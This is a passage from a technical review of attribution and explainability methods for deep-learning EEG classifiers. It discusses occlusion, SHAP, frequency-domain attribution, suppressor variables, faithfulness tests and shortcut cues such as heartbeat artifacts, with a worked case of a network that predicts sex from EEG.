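| Occlusion | 6 and 6, total 12 | 3 and 4, total 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3, total 6 | 2 and 3, total 5 |
| SHAP | 3 and 3, total 6 | 2 and 3, total 5 |

Products like this are common in real networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that DeepLIFT, the fast approximation that DeepSHAP builds on, loses completeness in networks that multiply signals, while integrated gradients keeps it.

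Occlusion can also understate the importance of inputs that carry the same information. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, and both are 3. Removing either one leaves the output at 3, so occlusion gives each input a score of 0, while SHAP gives each 1.5. Neighbouring electrodes record much the same activity, so occluding them one at a time can make every channel look unimportant. Occluding whole regions partly avoids this problem.

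Replacing a channel with zeros causes a further problem, because the model receives a flat line instead of a recording with one fewer electrode. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) dropped each channel with a probability of one half and averaged the fall in balanced accuracy over eight datasets. For the foundation model BrainOmni, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points when the dropped channels were filled with zeros, but by only 2.4 when they were removed from the input. For another foundation model, NeuroRVQ, the falls were 11.9 and 4.8 points. In both models, most of the apparent importance of the dropped channels came from the effect of the zeros.

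### From samples to channels and rhythms

A heat map over raw samples is hard to read when the signal oscillates. Suppose a network multiplies each voltage by a weight and adds up the products, and both the EEG and the weights form a 10 Hz wave. If the two waves are in step, each sample's contribution follows a squared cosine. The heat map then shows 20 stripes a second, with zero attribution wherever the EEG crosses zero volts, although those samples are as much a part of the rhythm as its peaks. If the weights lag by a quarter of a cycle, the stripes alternate between positive and negative and sum to zero. The network's output depends on the rhythm and its timing, which are properties of many samples together.

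The solution is to move the attribution from samples to frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a recording as a sum of waves with coefficients zₖ, and the inverse transform W turns these back into voltages. Placing W in front of the network as an extra fixed layer makes the coefficients the input, and the attribution can take one more step back:

contribution of zₖ = zₖ × Σₜ Wₜₖ × (contribution of xₜ) / xₜ.

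The total relevance stays the same. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced this method for LRP. On test signals with known informative frequencies, the relevance was spread almost evenly over time but sharply concentrated at those frequencies. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the fraction in the formula equals the average gradient, which avoids dividing by voltages close to zero. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that computing integrated gradients directly on the Fourier coefficients gives the same result.

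*EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026, preprint) applies the formula to EEG foundation models, then uses it again to move attributions from electrodes to places in the brain. In simulated EEG, the method recovered the informative frequencies almost perfectly and the location with 69.2% accuracy. In real epilepsy recordings, its accuracy in locating the region where the seizure began was 50%. Location is harder to recover because there are more possible sources in the brain than electrodes on the head, so many patterns of brain activity fit the same recording. Any error in the estimated sources carries over into the attribution.

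A frequency map computed from a window of T seconds can only separate frequencies that are at least about 1/T Hz apart. Two seconds of EEG is enough to distinguish 9 Hz from 10 Hz, but a tenth of a second is too short to separate alpha from delta. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes an apparent 10 Hz peak in such an analysis that came only from this limited resolution.

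To rank channels from a map, analysts add up each channel's contributions over time, and to find important moments, they add up the contributions of all channels at each time point. They have to decide whether to keep the signs, because contributions of +5 and −5 sum to 0 with signs and to 10 without. Summing absolute values shows that a channel like this matters, but it also adds up noise that would otherwise cancel, and the total no longer equals the score. For a global explanation, it makes sense to average within each person first, so that people with long recordings don't dominate. Averaging each time point across people only makes sense if the recordings line up, as they do after a flash or a sound but not at rest.

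### Band perturbation and easyPEASI

A more direct way to test a rhythm's influence is to change it and measure the effect on the prediction. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization of EEG* (2017) randomly changed the amplitude of each frequency band at each electrode many times in Temple's abnormal corpus, and correlated the changes with the network's output. The sign of the correlation shows whether more or less delta at an electrode, for example, makes the network more likely to predict "abnormal". *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* used the same approach and found that more delta and theta at the temporal electrodes T3 and T4 pushed a network towards "abnormal". The most important hand-made features matched this finding for T4 but not T3.

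The easyPEASI method is simpler. Nahmias (2020), in *Advances in Quantitative Characterizations of Electrophysiological Neural Activity*, his dissertation, describes the steps:

1. Train ten networks, each on a random 90% of the data.
2. Take the Fourier transform of every channel.
3. Within one frequency band, replace the coefficients with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation.
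4. Transform back to voltages and measure how far each network's accuracy falls.
5. Use a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks, to check whether the fall is larger than the variation among the ten networks.

The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows (an asterisk marks p < 0.01):

| Task | 1–4 Hz | 4–8 Hz | 8–12 Hz | 12–16 Hz | 16–25 Hz | 25–40 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
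| Abnormal or normal EEG | 5.9* | 4.0* | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Phenytoin or no drug, normal EEG | 6.9 | 15.7* | 21.0* | 6.7 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Levetiracetam or no drug, normal EEG | 6.5 | 13.9* | 18.1* | 5.6 | 9.9* | 0.7 |
| Phenytoin or no drug, abnormal EEG | 22.3* | 22.1* | 14.3* | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Levetiracetam or no drug, abnormal EEG | 12.0* | 5.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The result for abnormal EEG agrees with the earlier work, and the strong delta and theta effect of phenytoin fits the slowing the drug is known to cause. But Nahmias measured all these drops on the training data. This hardly matters for abnormal EEG, where the networks were about 81% accurate in training and 80% in testing. The drug networks were 82–86% accurate in training but only 64–69% in testing, so some of their drops may come from features of particular people that the networks memorised.

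Replacing a band's coefficients with random ones that have the same mean and standard deviation leaves the band's total power roughly unchanged but scrambles its peaks, phases and timing. A network that used only the amount of delta would therefore lose little accuracy, so a small drop does not prove that a band is unimportant. The method also perturbs all channels at once, so it cannot distinguish frontal delta caused by blinks from temporal delta caused by a lesion.

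Other ways of replacing a frequency band also have weaknesses. A filter can delete the band, but real EEG has no such gap. *timeXplain* (2020) substitutes the same band from another recording, which looks more natural but adds the other person's traits. *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (2024) warns that a network can respond to altered EEG in ways it wouldn't respond to real EEG. It also warns that bands depend on each other, so changing one at a time can miss their joint effect. Methods that learn which frequencies to keep partly address these problems. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), the early method FreqRISE needs many samples and gives noisy maps, and its successor FLEXtime assumes that the signal's frequencies don't change over time.

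A sham test detects the worst of these problems. The analyst transforms the signal and then reverses the transform without changing the spectrum, which should leave accuracy unchanged. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, ran this test on seven foundation models using Temple's abnormal corpus. Six were unaffected, but BENDR's balanced accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.500. Perturbing any band this way would have made BENDR look completely dependent on that band.

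A frequency band can also be important to a model without containing an important rhythm. EEG power falls off smoothly with frequency, and brain rhythms appear as peaks above this slope. When Bindra and Panwar flattened the slope, the balanced accuracy of the other six models fell by between 0.057 and 0.110. A steeper slope means more power at low frequencies, so a model that uses the slope may seem to use delta rhythms. The slope changes with age and alertness as well as disease.

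### Six methods on five foundation models

*EEG-Xplain*, a preprint by Ma and Wang (2026), compared occlusion, integrated gradients, SHAP, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of one recording. They tested these methods on the foundation models CBraMod, LaBraM, EEGPT, EEGMamba and BIOT. The data came from two Temple datasets, the abnormal corpus and a collection of labelled EEG events, and from a public dataset of 34 people with depression and 30 controls. They analysed only segments that the models had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, so the comparison can't show why the models make errors.

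Agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the model. For each method, Ma and Wang averaged the rank correlation between its channel scores and those of the other methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For CBraMod on abnormal EEG, this average was 0.87 for every method except Grad-CAM, which scored 0.48. Four methods gave the same five channels, mostly temporal ones, the highest scores, and SHAP's top five differed by one channel. For LaBraM on abnormal EEG, the average correlations were only 0.17 to 0.31. Grad-CAM often disagreed with the other methods, which Ma and Wang attributed to its design for convolutional networks. On the depression data, its average correlation for CBraMod was −0.36 in the control group.

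The agreement on abnormal EEG may come from a single person, because the table of results for the abnormal corpus gives the ID of one normal and one abnormal subject. The models also received different channels. LaBraM received single electrodes, while CBraMod received differences between neighbouring electrodes, so a high score for "F8-T4" can't be assigned to either electrode. Even perfect agreement would not show that the methods match what the model computes, which needs separate tests.

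The preprint has only weak evidence that the models depend on artifacts. In the healthy controls of the depression dataset, CBraMod's attributions gave a lot of diffuse weight to 30–45 Hz. Muscle activity is strong in this range, so Ma and Wang suggest that part of the signal doesn't come from the brain. This is reasonable, but they didn't remove the muscle activity or compare it with a muscle recording. They count weight on the forehead electrodes Fp1 and Fp2 in people with depression as clinically relevant, although these electrodes also record blinks most strongly. For EEGPT, four or more methods put the ear electrode A2 among the top five channels for normal EEG. The ear is a poor place to look for a normal brain rhythm, but the preprint doesn't discuss this result.

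They are also unclear about how they attribute predictions to frequency bands. One passage describes integrated gradients from a copy of the channel without the band to the original. By completeness, the attributions then sum to exactly the drop in score from filtering out the band, which occlusion computes by running the model twice. Another passage says that they applied integrated gradients to band power features, which is a different calculation.

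### Five methods on one depression model

In their May 2026 preprint *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid applied five explanation methods to the same model. They trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on two-second segments from the first five minutes of recordings from 70 patients with depression and 70 controls. On people excluded from training, it reached 91.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.976. They then ranked the 19 channels with DeepSHAP, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and permutation, which shuffles a channel's signals between segments.

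Kendall's tau measures agreement between two methods as the share of channel pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had a tau of 0.93, so they ordered only about 6 of 171 pairs differently. Permutation agreed with both almost as well (0.89 and 0.87). DeepSHAP agreed much less with the other methods. Its tau with them was 0.36 to 0.44, so it ordered about 48 to 55 pairs differently from each.

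Grad-CAM doesn't produce channel scores in this network, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with the input multiplied by its gradient. The 0.93 agreement is therefore probably between two closely related gradient methods, which makes it less impressive. DeepSHAP may disagree simply because its baseline was 40 real training segments, while integrated gradients used zeros or artificial noise. The product example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the scores. Another possible cause is that Šarčević and Frid ran DeepSHAP on test segments in general but integrated gradients only on correctly classified ones.

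The combined ranking put the right-sided electrodes T6, O2 and F4 near the top, along with Fz on the midline and T4 over the right temple. The preprint describes this as broadly consistent with earlier findings in depression but warns that it doesn't establish a biomarker. Importance was spread rather evenly over the scalp. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all channels score the same, was between 0.19 and 0.23 for every method. The preprint wrongly interprets the lowest value as the most concentrated. Because the scores are so close, the order of the top five channels may not mean much.

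The preprint also doesn't show whether the model depends on artifacts. Šarčević and Frid removed likely eye, muscle and heart components before training but did not test for what remained. Possible effects of medication and age are at least as pressing a concern. The controls took no psychiatric drugs, and the preprint doesn't describe the patients' medication. The men with depression were on average nine years older than the men in the control group. All five explanation methods could agree perfectly on which parts of the EEG drive the predictions even if those parts reflect age or medication rather than depression.

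### Patterns that should raise suspicion

Some patterns in an attribution deserve a closer look, even though most of them can have a genuine cause:

| Where the weight falls | Possible misleading cue | Possible genuine cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal channels, mainly below 4 Hz | Blinks and eye movements | Frontal slowing |
| Temporal and outer channels, above about 20 Hz | Jaw, face and neck muscles | Fast activity in a seizure |
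| A narrow peak at 50 or 60 Hz, or at the edge of a filter | Mains interference or equipment | None likely |
| The first minutes of recordings | Electrodes settling, the technician's checks | Differences in alertness |
| Ear electrodes, or all channels equally | The choice of reference | Widespread slowing |
| Regular bursts about once a second | Heartbeat | Periodic discharges |
| One channel, only in people from one site | A faulty electrode or amplifier | A local lesion, if few people are involved |

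Bias from the start of a recording is easy to miss, because most networks receive a few seconds at a time and an attribution within a segment can't show where in the recording the segment came from. Plotting the network's score against the minute of the recording can reveal this bias. Dropping the first minute, as the 2017 Temple study did, removes part of it.

A map with none of these patterns is only weak reassurance. Šarčević and Frid filtered out everything above 40 Hz, so mains interference could not have appeared in their maps. A difference in reference or amplifier can also change the size of the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, and the map would then appear to show ordinary brain activity.

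Širca and colleagues found probable eye-movement signals in data on real and imagined hand movements. For each task, they had chosen electrodes that should matter and control electrodes that should not. On two tasks from one public dataset, zeroing the control electrodes reduced most models' accuracy more than zeroing the motor electrodes. They attributed this to eye movements and left both tasks out of their attribution maps. On a different dataset of imagined movement, LaBraM, NeuroRVQ and a small convolutional network still put weight on frontal channels, while REVE and CBraMod did not, although all five had the same recordings to learn from.

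## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

When an attribution map highlights the forehead electrodes, the network may depend on them, or the explanation method may have produced the pattern by itself. A neurologist looking at the map can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to what the network computes.

Suppose a network detects dementia entirely from heartbeat signals in the EEG, because the patients' reference electrode picked them up and the controls' did not. An explanation method that mostly reproduces the input would score the largest waves highest, and these are often the alpha rhythm. Because dementia weakens alpha, the map would look convincing even though this network doesn't use alpha. A faithful method would mark each heartbeat with a narrow stripe, and a neurologist might well dismiss that map as an error.

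A method can even produce good-looking maps without using the network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, compared explanation methods on artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered. They included two edge detectors, simple filters that outline shapes and ignore the network. In the test where the shapes moved and rotated against smooth background noise, the edge detectors did at least as well as every real explanation method.

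### A channel can help without containing any signal

A good model can also produce an odd map. Let s be a brain signal that differs between patients and controls, and let n be the heartbeat, which is independent of s. Both have variance 1. One electrode records both, x₁ = s + n, and a second records only the heartbeat, x₂ = n. On its own, x₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with s, but the weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second channel, which statisticians call a suppressor, therefore gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

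Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. Their correction multiplies the covariance matrix of the channels by the weights. Here x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

- first channel: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
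- second channel: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is called the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one channel and the model's output, which is zero for the heartbeat channel.

The difference between weights and patterns can be large. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They also simulated 64 channels containing a signal, a strong distractor and noise. The weights of three classifiers correlated with the signal's true distribution at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. In a real recording of a relaxed person, they extracted five alpha components and tried to explain each with a single source in the brain. This worked well for the patterns (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) and badly for the weights (0.27 to 0.56).

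The pattern shows which channels contain the signal that the model has extracted, but not which channels the model depends on. If the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, the output changes from s to s + n. The output is also s + n in a hospital where the heartbeat reaches the first electrode twice as strongly, because (s + 2n) − n = s + n. Someone checking robustness therefore needs to see the weight of −1, which the pattern doesn't show, while someone studying the disease needs the pattern.

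Haufe and colleagues prove that for ordinary least-squares classifiers, a common case, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the diagnosis. An analyst could calculate this covariance without training a model, so the pattern contains no information about the model.

Attribution methods have the same difficulty. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for popular methods on a two-channel problem and found that most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor. The researchers count this as an error because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target. For an audit of the model, however, this attribution is correct because the model does use the channel.

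A map can't show whether the model subtracts the heartbeat or uses it as a shortcut by treating it as a sign of illness, because the heartbeat gets weight in both cases. Comparing the heart channel between patients and controls helps to separate the two cases, provided the comparison covers heart rate and amplitude as well as average voltage.

### Why the correction doesn't carry over to networks

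A linear model has one set of weights for every recording. A nonlinear network responds to the same channel differently depending on what the other channels contain, and a covariance can miss this entirely. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three channels:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The two signals and the distractor d are independent and have mean zero. The label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise, so the best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The third channel is again a suppressor, but now every channel has zero covariance with s₁s₂, because a high s₁ goes with a positive product as often as with a negative one. The correction that worked before therefore gives (0, 0, 0), which removes the two informative channels along with the suppressor.

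The example is also a problem for Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the label on its own, so the definition counts neither as important, although together with x₃ they determine the label completely. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that in nonlinear problems the information may lie only in the dependencies between features.

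Haufe and colleagues expected nonlinear models to have an exact conversion only in very special cases. Gjølbye and colleagues offer an approximate conversion called PatternLocal, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, then applies the covariance correction using training examples similar to that input. In the three-channel example, plain gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also outperformed the other explanation methods on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

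The PatternLocal paper does not test the method on EEG, and the method may suit EEG poorly. PatternLocal needs enough training examples close to each input, and those examples must be aligned with one another. Resting EEG recordings aren't aligned in time, so the method would probably have to use features such as band power at each electrode. With a few dozen patients, there may also be too few similar recordings to estimate a covariance.

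### Randomising the network

A simple test of faithfulness is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the explanation map again. If the map looks the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned. In a second version, the analyst retrains the network on shuffled diagnoses and compares the maps again.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, combined both tests with simulated EEG, so that they also knew the right answer. They placed sources in a realistic model of the head, calculated what 62 electrodes would record in one second, and added noise at five levels. They trained a convolutional network separately on each of three tasks:

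| What distinguishes the classes | Chance | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the source | 50% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Mainly the timing of a brief wave | 25% | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Frequency of a burst | 25% | 98.0% | 42.0% |

They then applied twelve attribution methods, measured how well each map matched the planted signal, and compared the maps before and after randomisation. A similarity above 0.5 after randomisation counted as a clear failure, and 0.3 to 0.5 as a weaker one. For the best-known methods, the results were:

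| Method | Finds the time | Finds the frequency | Finds the channels | Map changes after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Yes |
| LRP, input × gradient | Good | Good | Good | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Best, but worsens quickly with noise | Yes |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | Good | Good | Good | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | No |

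Saliency was the most common method in the EEG studies that Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal reviewed. Its maps matched the planted signal well, but they stayed similar when the network was untrained or had learned random labels. On real data, such a map could look right even if the network had learned nothing. They note that plain gradients were among the few methods that passed earlier tests on images, so a method that passes on one kind of data may fail on another.

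The shuffled-label test is harder to interpret than the random-weight test. A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise its examples, and it may do this using the largest wave in each. A faithful method would then highlight the same wave as it did for the network trained on the true labels.

The recommendation to use DeepLIFT or LRP also comes from a narrow set of tests. The twelve methods tested didn't include integrated gradients, occlusion or SHAP. LRP and input × gradient are nearly the same calculation in this kind of network, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Grad-CAM found the right channels partly because this network kept its channels separate until the last convolutional layer, which many EEG networks don't. The simulated recordings contained no blinks or muscle activity. None of the networks was a transformer, though most EEG foundation models are.

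An explanation can also pass these tests when the network is bad at its task. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a preprint on networks that remove artifacts from EEG, compared trained and untrained networks on recordings with movement artifacts. The untrained network performed much worse, but its explanations scored 0.64 for reliability, against 0.62 for the trained one.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

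If a map is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the prediction more than removing others. The deletion test for one recording goes like this:

1. Rank the channels by their attribution for the predicted class.
2. Remove the top channel, then the top two, then the top three, and note the predicted probability each time.
3. Repeat with the channels in random order.
4. Compare how fast the probability falls.

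*Cortical-SSM* (2025), which presents a network for decoding imagined movements, also uses the reverse of deletion, called insertion. Insertion starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is faithful. The paper concludes that the highlighted features are causally relevant to the model's predictions. This fairly describes what deletion measures, as long as "causally" refers to the model and not the brain.

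The random order matters because a network may perform badly when any channel is missing. Širca and colleagues found that much of the fall in performance can come from the zeros that replace the channel. Deletion can also make a correct ranking look wrong when neighbouring electrodes carry the same information, just as occlusion can understate their importance. The test also favours methods that resemble it, so occlusion with zeros has an advantage when the test zeroes channels too.

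Ma and Wang use deletion to check explanations of EEG foundation models. They remove the top-ranked features step by step and summarise the decline in the model's confidence with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is larger when confidence falls faster. A large AOPC is evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, even if the top-ranked features are a shortcut.

Deletion scores are also hard to compare between models. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), a preprint about heart recordings, compares a network given colour-coded traces with one given monochrome traces. The colour network's explanations scored as more faithful, but it also detected more at-risk heartbeats, and the faithfulness score depended heavily on whether the network had got the answer right. With one method, the median score was 0.698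 for at-risk beats that the colour network detected and −0.092 for those it missed. Across methods, the score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted probability, probably because a low probability has little room to fall. On the 20 at-risk beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network's advantage disappeared, and with three of the methods it reversed. A fair comparison therefore needs the same recordings and similar starting probabilities.

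Deletion tests don't solve the suppressor problem either. Removing x₂, the heartbeat channel, from the first example makes the output worse, so the test attributes to that channel a signal it doesn't contain. Comparing explanation methods with one another has the same weakness, because most of them assign importance to suppressors and would lead to the same wrong physiological interpretation.

### Repeating the training

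Networks start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can reach similar accuracy while relying on different cues. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* warns that the patterns a model finds are partly random, and recommends combining explanations over many data splits, starting weights or network designs before proposing a biomarker.

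In a study of working memory, researchers trained four networks, differing in design, training and input, to classify single trials of one memory task. The best results were about 65% accuracy. The researchers then altered the inputs to estimate which channels and frequency bands mattered. These varied between networks, but some were common to all four and fitted existing knowledge about attention and memory. The most accurate network appeared to use leftover artifact activity.

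Averaging the four maps would have made that artifact less visible, yet a developer would normally choose the most accurate network. An average over training runs shows what networks tend to learn from a dataset, which is useful for finding a biomarker, but an audit has to explain the particular network that will run in the hospital. Features common to every run aren't necessarily safe either, since all the networks may learn the same shortcut from the same data.

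Explanations that differ between training runs may still be faithful, because each map may correctly describe a different network. To separate the method's randomness from differences between networks, the analyst can compute the explanation several times for one network, changing only the method's random choices, and compare this variation with the variation between retrained networks. Data preparation is another source of variation. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) examined how preprocessing, network design and feature visualisation method each affect the interpretation of networks that decode responses to pictures and sounds.

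### A shortcut that nobody suspects

All of these tests check whether a map is correct, but a correct map may still fail to alert anyone to a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class, confirmed that the network depended on it, and compared that network's explanations with those of a clean network.

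Their similarity score for two maps runs from weak (0.2–0.4) through moderate (0.5–0.7) to high (above 0.75). For the tag on hand X-rays, the scores were:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged image: map against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tagged image: map against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
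| Both networks, untagged image: one map against the other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can find a visible cue in the image. In the second row, the maps also highlight the tag for a network that does not use it, which is a serious problem. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The third row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here too. This is clear for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two networks are very similar. For the other two methods the maps differ a lot, which is the better result by the paper's own definition. That difference would help little in practice, because the user would see only one of the two maps, and an untagged image has no tag to highlight.

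They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. The median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. Telling people about possible cues made a difference only for users of TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. Their median rating fell to 2.

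Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say that it's unclear whether the results apply to time series. For EEG, the objection probably applies most strongly to recording conditions. A mains peak in a frequency map is narrow and easy to recognise, like the tag. A different reference or amplifier resembles the blur, because it changes the whole recording slightly and leaves no obvious mark.

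*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It judges explanation methods by how much their explanations differ between networks that rely on a shortcut and clean networks that don't. This is a reasonable way to rank the methods, but using it to find a shortcut requires a clean network for comparison, which is hard to obtain without knowing which shortcut to exclude. The difference would also have to be larger than the difference between the explanations of two clean networks trained separately.

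Another approach is to analyze many maps together instead of one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes maps for many inputs and clusters them, so a group of recordings that the network classifies in an unusual way may stand out even if nobody predicted it. It has worked on simple cues in images. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that it works poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few examples break the link between the cue and the label. Small clinical EEG datasets often have this imbalance. In the depression data of Wong and colleagues, for example, one site had 216 patients and three controls.

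Developers can list many possible EEG shortcuts before seeing any map, including blinks, muscle activity, the heartbeat, mains interference, the reference, age and medication, and then check each one. Adebayo and colleagues' results support this approach for visible cues, and they advise computing maps on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class that it goes with. The approach can't find a cue that is missing from the list, and a test at a new hospital may reveal that something is wrong without showing what. Because of the false alarms in the table, a map that highlights a listed cue also isn't enough to show that the model uses it. To establish which of their networks used the tag without relying on a map, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class.

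## Tracing a suspicious cue by altering the signal

Altering the input, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag, also works for EEG. If an explanation puts weight on the heartbeat, the network may use the heartbeat. If it does, removing the heartbeat should change the network's output.

Jochmann and colleagues followed an explanation with an experiment in this way, using a network that detects a patient's sex. Nobody could say in advance which cue such a network would use. Van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018) report in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* that neither visual inspection nor conventional EEG measurements reliably reveal a person's sex.

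### A network that detects sex

Jochmann and colleagues used recordings of adults that neurologists had judged normal, one per patient, from Temple's abnormal corpus. They trained the network on 1,140 patients and tested it on 142 others, 81 women and 61 men. An algorithm picked the 50 cleanest four-second segments from each recording, and the network predicted the patient's sex by majority vote over those segments. Although neurologists had judged their recordings normal, more than half of the patients had epilepsy, an affective disorder or headaches, and more than half took drugs that affect the EEG.

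The network was the small one, whose two trained layers are the 16 kernels and the 16 weights that combine their matches. A kernel with a positive weight pushes the prediction towards "male", and one with a negative weight pushes it towards "female".

With so few parts, the researchers could calculate relevance without a general explanation method:

1. For each kernel and each 300-millisecond window, find the moment where the kernel matches the EEG best. The network ignores the rest of the window.
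2. Multiply the EEG at that moment by the kernel, point by point.
3. Scale the products by the strength of the match and by the kernel's weight.
4. Add up the results for all kernels and windows, which gives one value for every channel and time point.

The strength of the match is itself the sum of the products in step 2, so strong matches count extra. As a result, unlike in LRP, the relevance values don't add up to the network's score.

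### Relevance around the heartbeat

The recordings also had an electrocardiogram (ECG) channel, which records the heart's electrical activity. In single segments of raw EEG, relevance was concentrated at the QRS complexes, the sharp spikes that appear when the heart's main chambers contract. To check whether this pattern held across patients, Jochmann and colleagues summed the absolute relevance over all EEG channels and averaged it around the QRS complexes of all test patients.

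Most brain activity isn't synchronised with the heart, so this average should be roughly flat if a network ignores the heartbeat. For the network trained on raw EEG, it rose at the QRS complex but not at the T wave, the slower wave that follows, or when the pulse wave would normally occur. When the researchers removed artifacts with independent component analysis and trained again, the average became flat.

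The peak alone is not conclusive. A QRS complex is a large, sharp wave, and the relevance calculation favours large voltages and strong matches, so even random kernels might produce a peak there. An untrained network would have been a useful control. The kernels are better evidence because they looked more like a QRS complex after training on raw data than on cleaned data.

### What remained after each alteration

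The researchers then altered the recordings in several ways, training 30 networks on each version of the data:

| Data | What the alteration removes | Balanced accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG | Nothing | 78% | < 0.001 |
| Cleaned EEG | Heart and eye components | 74% | < 0.001 |
| Cleaned, one frequency band at a time | The other bands | 70–74% | < 0.001 |
| Cleaned, time points shuffled | Waveforms and rhythms | 68% | 0.002 |
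| Cleaned, each channel shifted separately | The timing between channels | 61% | 0.17 |
| ECG channel alone | All EEG channels | 58% | 0.22 |

A majority vote of 30 larger networks, trained on raw EEG, reached 81%.

Shuffling keeps the 21 voltages from each instant together but puts the instants in random order. This destroys any rhythm, yet the networks still detected sex, so they must have used the distribution of voltage over the scalp. Jochmann and colleagues suggest that anatomy partly explains this, since brain size affects how signals spread to the electrodes. This is plausible, but shuffling also preserves the heartbeat's distribution over the scalp, so any heart signal left after cleaning could also have helped them.

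The fall from 78% to 74% is weak evidence about the heart in particular. Cleaning removed an average of two components per recording, including eye movements as well as heartbeats. Removing each kind separately would have distinguished their effects. The fall is also small, about six of the 142 test patients. The paper gives a standard deviation of 2 points for each figure, but this measures only how much the results varied between retrained networks tested on the same patients.

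The two non-significant results don't show that the information was absent. The significance test compared plain accuracy with 57%, the share of women, and corrected for 15 comparisons. With 142 patients, a network needed about 69% accuracy to reach significance. But the training gave men and women equal weight, so it makes more sense to compare balanced accuracy with 50%. By a rough calculation, the 61% is 2.6 standard errors above chance, and the 58% from the ECG is 1.9 above.

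Shifting the channels also removes less than Jochmann and colleagues claim. They moved each channel by up to 200 milliseconds and say this destroyed the distribution over the scalp. But each channel's amplitude is unchanged, and 200 milliseconds is only a fifth of a cycle at 1 Hz, though it is two full cycles at 10 Hz. The experiment does show that much of the usable information lies in how the channels vary together.

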